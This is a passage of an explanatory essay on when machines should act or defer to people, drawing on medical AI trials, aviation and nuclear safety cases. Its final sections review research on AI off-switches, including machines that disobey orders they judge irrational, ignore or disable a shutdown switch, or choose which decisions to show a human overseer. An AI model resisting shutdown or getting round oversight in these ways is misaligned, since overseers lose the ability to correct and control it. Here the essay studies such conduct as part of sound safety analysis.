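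Experts can also reject an AI's advice too readily. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with an AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Professors then accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of their disagreements, and residents in 80% or more. When clinicians kept disagreeing, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time (42% for professors). In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

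### When the pair does worse than one partner

Rejecting good advice matters because it can cost more than catching bad advice gains. For a yes-or-no decision, the arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the share of the machine's suggestions that are right, *a* the share of right suggestions that the person accepts, and *r* the share of wrong ones that the person rejects. Then

accuracy of the pair = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

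and the pair beats the machine alone only if (1 − *p*) × *r* is greater than *p* × (1 − *a*).

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected about 39% of its wrong suggestions, but also about 28% of its right ones. Together they were therefore right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points below the AI alone.

The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. If the machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error but also rejects 2% of the good suggestions makes the results worse. However, the formula counts all errors equally. If a needless rejection causes a short delay and a missed error destroys two airliners, a reviewer who lowers the average accuracy may still be well worth having.

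The broadest evidence on human-AI pairs comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as at level 4. Measured by Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

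That average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team used the same set-up for several tasks and got both results:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

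Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but results varied enormously between experiments, and much of the variation is unexplained. *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* (Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler) lists 24 factors that affect how well people and AI perform together, many of which depend on one another.

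If the pattern holds, human approval helps most while people are better than the machine at the task, and it reduces accuracy once the machine is better. Machines may already be better at diagnosis from written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

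The results for complex sepsis cases look more like those for the bird photographs. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on cases where an AI did badly. Always following the AI's recommendation would have produced the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time without AI and 56.3% of the time when they saw the recommendation. That gain wasn't statistically significant, but the physicians who saw the recommendation clearly didn't just follow it.

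Physicians who saw the AI's plan chose that exact plan more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or poor. When it was poor, many chose a similar plan instead, such as one step more or less fluid, and this seems to have helped them avoid the AI's mistakes. They were far more likely to find the best treatment than those who chose something quite different.

Physicians in the experiment who saw two or three options to consider, which is close to level 3, chose the best treatment 47.9% of the time. Those who saw options to avoid chose it 42.9% of the time. Neither group did better than physicians with no AI, so automation below level 4 didn't help. Automation above level 4 might have hurt, because a physician who can only approve or reject a plan, as at level 5, can't easily shift it by one step.

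### The objection that approval gives false assurance

People who must approve decisions catch some errors but miss many. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, but an agency can get round the restriction by adding a person who rubber-stamps them. Others require that a person have discretion to override the algorithm, or that oversight be "meaningful". Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Green argues that requiring human approval can therefore be harmful in some cases, because it leads everyone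 else to stop worrying.

The second half of the objection is that requiring approval shifts blame. Senior officials decide to buy an algorithm and set the terms of its use, but the caseworker or police officer who has to approve each output looks responsible when something goes wrong. Green thinks this lets agencies and vendors adopt poor algorithms and escape the consequences.

Green also sees a contradiction in some guidance that calls for people to override an algorithm often to prove that they are really deciding. If officials distrust an algorithm that much, they should improve it or stop using it. Instead of relying on oversight by individuals, Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human checks work, and then get public review and approval before using it.

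A stricter position would keep decision tools out of high-stakes work, with narrow exceptions, until they are clearly better than people. On this view, complacency is most dangerous when a machine is good but not good enough, because people stay alert with a poor machine and their inattention hardly matters with a nearly perfect one. Designers would therefore divide a decision into parts, give the machine only the parts it does clearly better than people, and let it do those without a human checker. This is almost the reverse of the National Research Council panel's rule, which has a person check the machine wherever risk is high.

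The sepsis study shows a problem with this position. Before testing physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues compared the AI's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 past patients had received. The AI's choices were better overall, but its advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems and for those whose possible treatments varied most. A hospital that removed the human check because the AI beat doctors on average would also have removed it from these complex cases, where doctors may have done better.

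Green is also a little too pessimistic about checking, because human checks sometimes work. Green mentions one evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and the sepsis physicians also improved on bad advice. These successes strengthen Green's demand for evidence in each case, since nobody can assume in advance that a particular check will work. The problem of blame remains, because even an excellent reviewer misses some errors and gets blamed for them.

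### Measures meant to improve checking

Having people decide before they see the advice does not always stop them from accepting wrong advice. In the eardrum experiment, every participant had already recorded a diagnosis, but wrong advice still led them to abandon over half of their correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, got a better result with 46 dermatology physicians, who answered each question, saw an AI's answer with its sources and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong.

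Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much the order matters. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements worked better than conventional resources, but working with the AI was not clearly better than leaving the diagnosis to the AI alone. Deciding first takes little effort and may preserve some independence, but it isn't a strong defence on its own.

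Showing people the evidence behind an AI's answer can make them more likely to accept a wrong one. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians kept their own right answer over the AI's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's answer in the cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, a plausible citation seems as likely to make people less critical as to inform them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays of the AI's reasoning didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or confidence levels across their 106 experiments.

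An independent warning has worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light is more interesting because it shows which recommendations to doubt, but it would fail when all the models make the same mistake.

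Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent commission errors by hiding the bad advice altogether. Their filter was far better than any real one, because it used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. In place of each hidden prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them. Accuracy recovered from 50% to 55%, still below the 62% that clinicians achieved without AI. Unneeded treatment returned to its normal rate, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that patients had, compared with 31% without AI. They may have assumed that a hidden prediction meant nothing was wrong, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

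The panel suggested making the person carry out the action by hand or voice. None of these trials compared this with one-click approval. But the clinicians in the trials had to enter a diagnosis or treatment themselves, and wrong advice still misled them, so the extra action is at best a partial remedy.

Indirect evidence supports limiting the caseload. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on complacency found that it was worse when other tasks competed for a person's attention. The medical trials didn't vary the workload, and most gave participants a fairly large amount of time. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per decision, and Goh and colleagues allowed an hour for up to six cases. A controller with a full sector, or a programmer clicking through a software agent's requests for permission, has much less time and will probably catch fewer errors.

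## When should a machine make a high-risk decision?

A machine that waits for approval gives a person the chance to catch its errors, but the delay adds risk. While a controller considers a suggested turn, the two airliners keep closing on each other. Whether the panel's rule gives the right answer depends on how the benefit of catching errors compares with the harm from the delay, and simple algebra shows which quantities matter.

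### The rule as a comparison of losses

Let *p* now be the machine's error rate, and let *C* be the cost of an error that nobody corrects. A person recovers from the machine's errors with probability *r*ₛ if the machine suggests and *r*ₐ if it acts. Waiting for the person costs *d* every time, including the many times when the machine was right. The average loss per decision is then

loss if the machine suggests = *p* × *C* × (1 − *r*ₛ) + *d*

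loss if the machine acts = *p* × *C* × (1 − *r*ₐ)

Suggesting has the lower loss if

*p* × *C* × (*r*ₛ − *r*ₐ) > *d*

The left side is the benefit of catching errors that people would not have caught if the machine had not waited, and the right side is the loss from waiting.

In a hypothetical case, the machine errs in 0.5% of decisions, and each uncorrected error causes a loss of 1,000. People correct 60% of the errors when the machine suggests a decision and 20% when it acts. Suggesting therefore saves 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.4 = 2 per decision, so it is the better design if the loss from waiting is less than 2 per decision.

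| Illustrative loss per decision | Waiting costs 1 | Waiting costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine suggests | 3 | 5 |
| Machine acts | 4 | 4 |

This reproduces the panel's rule. The product *p* × *C* is risk as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defined it, so suggesting is better whenever the risk is above *d* / (*r*ₛ − *r*ₐ). With a delay cost of 1, that threshold is 2.5, and the decision in the example, with a risk of 5, is above it. Uncertainty about the situation, or about what an action will cause, tends to raise *p* and so pushes in the same direction. (A machine's uncertainty about what people want may be a separate reason to ask them.)

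The panel gave no threshold for risk, and the formula suggests that no single threshold would work. Two decisions with the same risk can need different levels of automation if only one of them can wait.

Whether a machine should act automatically also depends on the recovery gap, *r*ₛ − *r*ₐ, which designers know little about. Experiments on recovery have found gaps of different sizes, sometimes in opposite directions. If the gap in the example were 5 percentage points instead of 40, the gain would fall from 2 to 0.25, and even a short delay could favour automatic action.

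The formula also leaves out good suggestions that people reject. If a reviewer rejects one good suggestion in 1,000, at a cost of 1,000 each time, those mistakes and a delay cost of 1 together use up almost all the gain.

A more accurate machine also changes the answer when delay has a cost. With a delay cost of 1, the machine should act once its error rate falls below 0.25%, as long as people's recovery rates stay the same. Greater accuracy made no difference in the earlier example of a machine that errs once in 10,000 conflicts, because the delay cost was zero.

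### Two kinds of error

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected value to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. Their criterion requires the rate at which each one misses real failures, the rate at which each one raises false alarms, how common failures are, and what right and wrong decisions cost or gain. If one counts only the losses, the comparison looks like this:

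loss = P(failure) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, as an invented example, that a missed failure causes a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm a loss of 10. The machine misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal cases. The person misses 10% of failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.5% of normal cases. If one case in 1,000 is a real failure, the expected loss per case is 0.15 for the person and 0.21 for the machine, so the person is the better choice despite missing ten times as many failures. If one case in 100 is a real failure, the machine is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.30 compared with 1.05 for the person.

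So a designer can't choose between them from their accuracy alone. The single error rate *p* doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. The split between the two matters even more for a machine that acts by itself, because a false alarm then causes a real manoeuvre or shutdown.

### How failures become harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the amount of automation into the calculation directly. They write the expected loss per decision as

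expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm, and A is the amount of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given that amount of automation. In the earlier notation, P(F) is *p*, the middle term is 1 − *r*, and the average severity is *C*. A person's recovery therefore has the same value in the formula as in the inequality.

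Srivastava and Sah derive the formula by assuming that harm happens only after a failure, that nothing is lost without harm, and that the failure rate doesn't depend on how much the system automates. They add that if carrying out a failed output always does harm, the middle term is just the probability that the system carries it out. This is useful because engineers can measure how fast people detect a fault, how long a stop takes and whether an override works.

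The assumptions are fairly strong. The formula assumes that harm requires a machine failure, so it leaves out harm caused when a person overrules a machine that is working correctly, as clinicians in the medical trials sometimes did. The failure rate may also change with automation. Srivastava and Sah point out that a highly automated system may get more testing, which lowers its failure rate, or may handle so many more decisions that it encounters more unusual cases.

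In one invented example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month. Its system fails on 3% of them, and a failure that leads to harm costs $50,000 on average. With little oversight, 85% of failures lead to harm. Human review costs $100,000 and lowers that share to 15%, which reduces the expected loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000 a month.

A reviewer who catches 85% of failures would do much better than most of the clinicians who saw wrong advice, but in this example a much less accurate reviewer would be enough. At $100 per application, the review pays for itself if it catches about 7 percentage points more failures than the automated system's own controls. When errors are this common and expensive, and a short wait harms nobody, even poor reviewers are worth having.

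### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah take their real-world example from Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The system traded for 45 minutes before anyone halted it, and the firm lost $440 million.

They put this loss into their formula, using 0.9 for the chance that a failure leads to harm and $500 million, their estimate of the most Knight could have lost, for the severity. In millions of dollars:

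440 ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × 500

This gives P(F) ≈ 0.98, and they conclude that failure was nearly certain each time Knight deployed software.

The 0.98 is not an estimated failure rate, because Srivastava and Sah used the loss from a single deployment, which they had picked because it failed, as the expected loss. Expected loss is an average over all deployments, including the ones that went well. If only one in 1,000 of Knight's deployments failed like this, the expected loss per deployment would be $450,000, but the loss on the day of the failure could still be $440 million. Estimating the failure rate would require knowing how many deployments Knight made and how many of them failed.

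The calculated failure probability also depends on the guess about the maximum loss. A guess of $600 million gives 0.81, and a guess of $450 million gives 1.09, which is impossible.

They then calculate that stronger oversight would have reduced the loss by 83%. That figure does not depend on the 0.98, but only because it comes from comparing two assumed probabilities of harm, 0.15 with the oversight and 0.9 without it.

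Knight lost nearly $10 million a minute on average, so a halt after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $49 million if it had built up evenly. Knight traded too fast for people to approve every order. The best safeguard may have been more automation, because a program that stops trading when orders look abnormal could have acted within seconds.

### When waiting costs more as the stakes rise

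Srivastava and Sah also add the costs of automation and of human oversight to the expected loss, and look for the amount of automation that gives the lowest total. They find that this amount falls as failures become more likely or more severe. Their result is close to a continuous version of the panel's rule.

However, they treat the drawbacks of oversight as separate from the severity of the harm. This is reasonable for a lender, since a reviewer's salary doesn't depend on the size of the loan. But when two airliners are converging, delay puts the same lives at risk as a wrong decision.

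Suppose, then, that waiting costs a fixed share *k* of the stakes, so *d* = *k* × *C*. The stakes cancel, and suggesting is better only if

*p* × (*r*ₛ − *r*ₐ) > *k*

With the earlier illustrative numbers, the left side is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. Losses from delay of 1 and 3 correspond to *k* = 0.001 and *k* = 0.003. If the stakes rise tenfold, the gain from suggesting rises from 2 to 20, but the losses from delay rise to 10 and 30, so neither answer changes. High stakes therefore no longer favour leaving the decision to a person, and only increase the loss from choosing the wrong level.

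In an emergency where a late response is as bad as a wrong one, *k* is the share of cases in which the person responds too late. The recovery gap can't be larger than 1, so suggesting can't be the better option if people are late more often than the machine is wrong. If the machine errs once in 200 cases, even people with perfect judgement would have to respond in time in more than 199 cases out of 200 for suggesting to be better.

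### How much time people have

A person can recover from an error only if the available time is longer than the response time. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares how much time several warning systems leave for a response. The last row of the table comes from *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003).

| Situation | Time available | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
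| Airliner flying towards high ground | 20 to 30 seconds after the urgent warning | Climb away |
| Two airliners on a collision course | 15 to 35 seconds before they are closest | Start the recommended climb or descent within 5 seconds |
| Car about to hit something | A few seconds | Brake or steer |
| Engine failure near the end of a take-off run | 1 to 2 seconds | Recognise the alert, analyse it, decide and start to act |

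TCAS, the collision warning system for airliners, works at level 4 because it recommends a climb or descent that the pilot can disregard. Fifteen seconds is usually enough for a trained pilot to follow an instruction, but hardly enough to check it. TCAS also coordinates its advice so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew followed its TCAS advice to descend and the other descended despite TCAS advice to climb. The freedom to reject advice is much less valuable when another crew is relying on the pilot to accept it.

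### Reactor shutdown and the 30-minute rule

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave automatic reactor shutdown as an exception to their rule. Nuclear regulators have applied the same idea through rules about response time. NRC's *Item B-17* describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's effort, begun in 1978, to determine how much time operators need for safety actions and when a plant must act automatically. At the time, existing plants relied on operators to respond to some disturbances. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) was a US standard for deciding which actions could be left to operators. The current edition, American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the times.

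In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and to work without human help during that time. European regulators also use 30 minutes, but they count from when the fault occurs, while ONR counts from when the operators have an indication of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

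The crew may need the 30 minutes to find out what has gone wrong, because many different faults can occur in a power reactor and some are hard to tell apart. ONR accepts that operators of simpler plants may justify a shorter time, and it doesn't apply the expectation to severe accidents beyond those the plant's designers planned for. Much like the panel's upper limit, the 30 minutes is a default that evidence can overturn, but ONR wants designers to justify relying on a person, whereas the panel wanted them to justify letting the machine decide.

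Under ONR's rule, operators should be able to start a safety system but not cancel a correct safety action. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island illustrates the danger of cancelling one. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators had misread the state of the reactor and cut it back. The word "correct" weakens the rule, because a crew that wants to cancel an action presumably thinks it is incorrect.

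Automatic shutdown is easy to defend because an unneeded shutdown loses some electricity production, while a missed one can damage the core. The case for automating slower responses is less clear. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube at levels 5, 6 and 7. Inagaki reports that level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto, was fastest on average, but level 7 gave the operator the least mental work. A designer would have to decide whether speed or a lower mental workload matters more.

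### Rejecting a take-off

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot has to stop or take off on the remaining power. The standard rule is to stop below a speed called V1 and continue above it. Pilots often call V1 the decision speed, but "action speed" would be more accurate, according to Code7700 (2019), a website for professional pilots. Under US regulations, V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop within the available distance, so the pilot must have decided by then. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose its most critical engine and still take off safely.

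Inagaki used expected loss to model when a machine should make the decision after an engine alert. The alert may be false, and the pilot may hesitate, unsure whether to believe it. The pilot may also misunderstand it, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the situation.

Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Well below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the circumstances. The inequality above helps explain why. At low speed, a second's hesitation uses up some spare runway, but near V1 it can turn a safe stop into an overrun. The harm from delay rises steeply within a few seconds, so the best level of automation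 changes during a single take-off.

The conclusion is proved for a model, and real engine alerts, pilots and runways may not fit the model's assumptions. Inagaki also considered keeping the pilot in charge and improving the display. An "engine failure" alert means "stop" if it comes before V1 and "go" if it comes after, and pilots sometimes misjudge which applies. In the original analysis, published in 2000, Inagaki found that conventional warnings did not effectively reduce accidents from rejected take-offs. A display that shows "Go" or "Abort" should help, but in an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

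### Avoiding the ground

The clearest success for automatic action is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

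Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and a terrain map to predict a collision. It first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot doesn't pull up hard enough, it takes control, flies the aircraft clear and then, as Janes describes, hands control back. Inagaki puts it at level 6, because the pilot has a chance to respond before the machine acts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had put the same kind of system at level 7, which shows how loosely the scale fits real equipment.

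Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop it, had earlier counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the figure of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft when announcing that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also install it on two types of aircraft.

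These counts come from the system's developers, and they don't include unneeded pull-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent. They are still good evidence, because it's fairly clear that an unconscious pilot in a dive would otherwise have crashed. Unconscious pilots can't act on a suggestion, so a limit at level 4 would not protect them. The system leaves the pilot time to act and steps in only when a collision is close, so it interferes little with a pilot who is paying attention.

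### When fast action was the hazard

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are the opposite case. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to adjust the aircraft's handling when its nose was too high. If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used one sensor at a time and acted without the pilots' approval.

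On both flights, that sensor gave a falsely high reading. Neither aircraft was in danger of stalling, but MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Pilots could stop it by switching off the motor that moved the stabiliser. The day before the first crash, a crew with the same fault did so and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before that crash. Crews had to work out what was happening while they were close to the ground and several other warnings were going off.

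In terms of the inequality, the chance of recovery after automatic action was low, and an uncorrected error meant losing the aircraft. The error rate was also misleading, because the false reading kept causing the same bad decision. Unlike an unneeded pull-up in a fighter, an unneeded MCAS command moved the airliner towards the ground, which used up the time the pilots needed to correct the error.

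Boeing's redesigned software still acts automatically, but it compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't push the plane's nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes made automatic action safer by checking the data and limiting what a wrong action could do. A position on a ten-level scale doesn't capture these safeguards.

Like bad sensors, conflict between a pilot and an autopilot can be dangerous. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to descend without properly cancelling the command. As Inagaki explains, the autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and corrected for it, so the pilot pushed harder. The aircraft stalled and crashed. The autopilot was following an instruction the pilot no longer wanted, and the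 design didn't settle which of them should give way.

A crash near Cali, Colombia, a year later, by contrast, supports letting the machine act. The crew of a Boeing 757 responded at once to a terrain warning and applied full thrust, but forgot that the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, were still out. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been avoided if the aircraft had retracted them automatically. Pilots hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together, so automatic retraction would have helped carry out the crew's decision, with little risk of going against it.

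### Minimum levels

Some decisions need a minimum level of automation as well as a maximum. The case for a minimum is good if people would act too late more often than the machine would be wrong, and if an unneeded action would do little damage. Reactor shutdown and ground-collision avoidance meet both conditions. MCAS did not, because an unneeded action could destroy the aircraft. Deciding whether to stop or continue a take-off close to V1 is harder, because either choice can be disastrous if it is wrong, so a machine has to be accurate as well as fast.

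A minimum level of automation would be of little use if people had to switch it on when they needed it. Inagaki cites an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which tired participants were less likely to turn on automation meant to help them. People in trouble may be too occupied to turn it on, and an unconscious pilot can't.

The minimum level and the upper limit can apply to different decisions about the same machine. A reactor should shut down automatically, but restarting it is usually not urgent, so operators can take the time to find out why it stopped. Delaying the restart loses production, but a wrong decision could be far worse, which is the kind of case the panel had in mind.

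Sometimes no level of automation is safe, because people are too slow and the machine isn't good enough. The designer then has to change something else, such as how much time people have to act. ONR expects a plant's safety systems to be large enough, with enough cooling water, for example, that nobody has to step in early. Air traffic managers could also give people more time by keeping aircraft further apart, but this would lose some of the capacity that automation was supposed to add.

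## Does uncertainty favour leaving the decision to a person?

The National Research Council panel treated uncertainty as a reason to leave a decision with the controller. In formal theory, the answer depends on who is uncertain. Computer scientists have proved that a machine that is unsure what people want does better if a person can veto its actions. Economists and political scientists have shown that someone who is unsure about the situation often does better to hand the decision to an expert, which could be a machine.

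### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person allows it or switches the robot off. Waiting for permission is level 5 on the panel's scale, one step above the panel's limit. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it has only a probability distribution over how much the action would benefit them.

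Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

| What happens | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| The robot switches itself off | | 0 |
| The robot asks a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
| The robot asks a person who errs at rate *e* | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* | 6 − 10*e* |

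A perfect veto adds 4 because it blocks the bad 40% of cases and lets the good 60% through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person allows an action exactly when it benefits them, asking never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. The reason is the same as why free information can't hurt someone who uses it sensibly.

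The gain from a veto shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with a mean of 2, a perfect veto adds about 3.1 when the standard deviation is 10, about 0.17 when it is 2, and less than 0.01 when it is 1. The last gain is too small to justify even a question that takes very little time or effort.

An imperfect person changes the answer too. In the example, asking is better than acting only if 6 − 10*e* is greater than 2, so *e* has to be below 0.4. If asking costs 1, *e* has to be below 0.3. The 0.4 is also the robot's own error rate, since a robot that acts at once is wrong 40% of the time. With *p* as the machine's error rate again, the gain from asking is

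10 × (*p* − *e*)

If a good result would help as much as a bad one would harm, and asking the person has no downside, deferring to the person is better only when they make mistakes less often than the robot. The robot's uncertainty therefore matters only in comparison with the person's.

The condition is much weaker when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the action gains 10 in 99% of cases and loses 500 in the other 1%. The robot is fairly certain that the action will turn out well, but a person who errs up to about 34% of the time, in either direction, is still worth asking. The main reason to ask is the size of the possible loss, rather than the robot's uncertainty.

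Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out a version for a person who mostly errs when little is at stake:

gain from asking = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here *U* is the value of the action, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's estimate of it. The person allows the action with probability π(*U*), and the slope π′ measures how strongly the person's answer depends on the action's value. The last term is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot's best guess at random. Uncertainty therefore favours asking only to the extent that the person's answers carry information. The paper gives the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch because a toddler's answers carry very little information.

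The panel also mentioned task complexity, which matters in the game too. A designer could make a robot more willing to ask by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the robot would then be less useful. In the researchers' simulations, this loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. Complexity may make human oversight more desirable, but encouraging oversight in this way also sacrifices more of the robot's usefulness when the task is complex.

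### Imperfect people and faulty machines

People give bad orders as well as bad vetoes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does what seems best. If the second robot's model of the person is right, it never does worse on average than the first, and it does better whenever the person is less than perfectly rational. The less rational the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn their preferences, because their orders are less reliable evidence.

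That result depends on the robot's model of what the person cares about. When the model left some of those things out, the simulated robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues tried a simple safeguard in which the robot obeyed the first ten orders, checked how well its model fit them, and kept obeying if the fit was poor. This helped robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others in the long run. They concluded that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but should err towards obedience for now.

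Carey (2017) raises a more serious problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the person has. In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54.

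The faulty machine is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but it calculates that the gamble is better in both cases, so nothing the person says can change its choice. It loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can earn more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the person does. An off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help.

A switch that the machine must obey does help, because the person can order the safe action and switch the machine off if it starts to gamble. This yields 1 with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The benefit disappears if the machine can get around the switch. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified part of the system rather than on all of the machine's beliefs being right.

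*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are not fully rational, a machine will disable its off switch unless it has some uncertainty. Carey's example shows that some uncertainty isn't enough, because the machine may be uncertain about the wrong thing. A designer can't detect that kind of error from the machine's own estimate of its uncertainty, which is a good argument for a fixed limit.

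Asking a person about every decision can hide the ones that need their attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) covers situations in which the machine and the person each have information that the other lacks. In one example, only the machine can distinguish ordinary proposals from doubtful ones, and only the person knows whether they would object to a doubtful one. If the machine asks only about doubtful proposals, the person knows that any proposal they are asked about is doubtful. If it asks about all of them, the person can't tell them apart and must either let the doubtful ones through or block good ones too. A rule that sends every decision of a certain type to a person has this weakness, unless the machine also shows how confident it is in each one.

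### Machines that ask for help

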